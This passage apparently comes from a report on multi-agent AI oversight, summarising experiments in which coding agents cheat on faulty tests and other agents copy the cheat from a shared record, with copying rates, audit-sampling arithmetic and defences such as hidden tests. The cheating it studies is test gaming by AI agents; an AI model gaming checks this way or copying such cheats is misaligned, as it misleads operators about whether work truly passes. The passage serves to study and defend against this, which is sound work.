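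Catching a cheat did not fully stop other agents from copying it. When the record noted that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In one test, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record still cheated, because they had learned a method that worked, even if it was against the rules.

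Vaid also placed one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Some of this gap may reflect differences between problems, since agents were also more likely to cheat after seeing honest teammates fail. The experiments that changed only the record are stronger evidence of copying.

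All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat, so the rates may be very different in ordinary work. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes signs of similar spread among OpenAI agents that used a shared message board. The strength of the effect is unclear because agents that found the board were probably already looking for ways to cheat.

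If agents can copy cheating from one another, the operator should spread audits across teams. Suppose one run in ten involves cheating, audits always detect it, and the operator can audit five runs. If runs are independent, the operator has a 41% chance of finding a cheat. If cheating instead spreads to every run in one team out of ten, auditing five runs from the same team gives only a 10% chance, while auditing one run from each of five teams gives about a 41% chance. After finding a cheat, the operator should examine other runs that had access to the same record before returning to random audits.

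A cheat that enters a shared record also affects the data behind the sequential tests. It can change many runs at once, so new runs may no longer resemble the labelled ones that E-valuator relies on. If the automatic check accepts the cheats, they also enter the next set of labelled runs as successes.

In Vaid's experiments, after an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record had not yet labelled the cheat, but 82% did if it had already labelled the cheat as accepted. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes tests that the agents can't see. An operator could also keep work out of the shared record until it has been checked.
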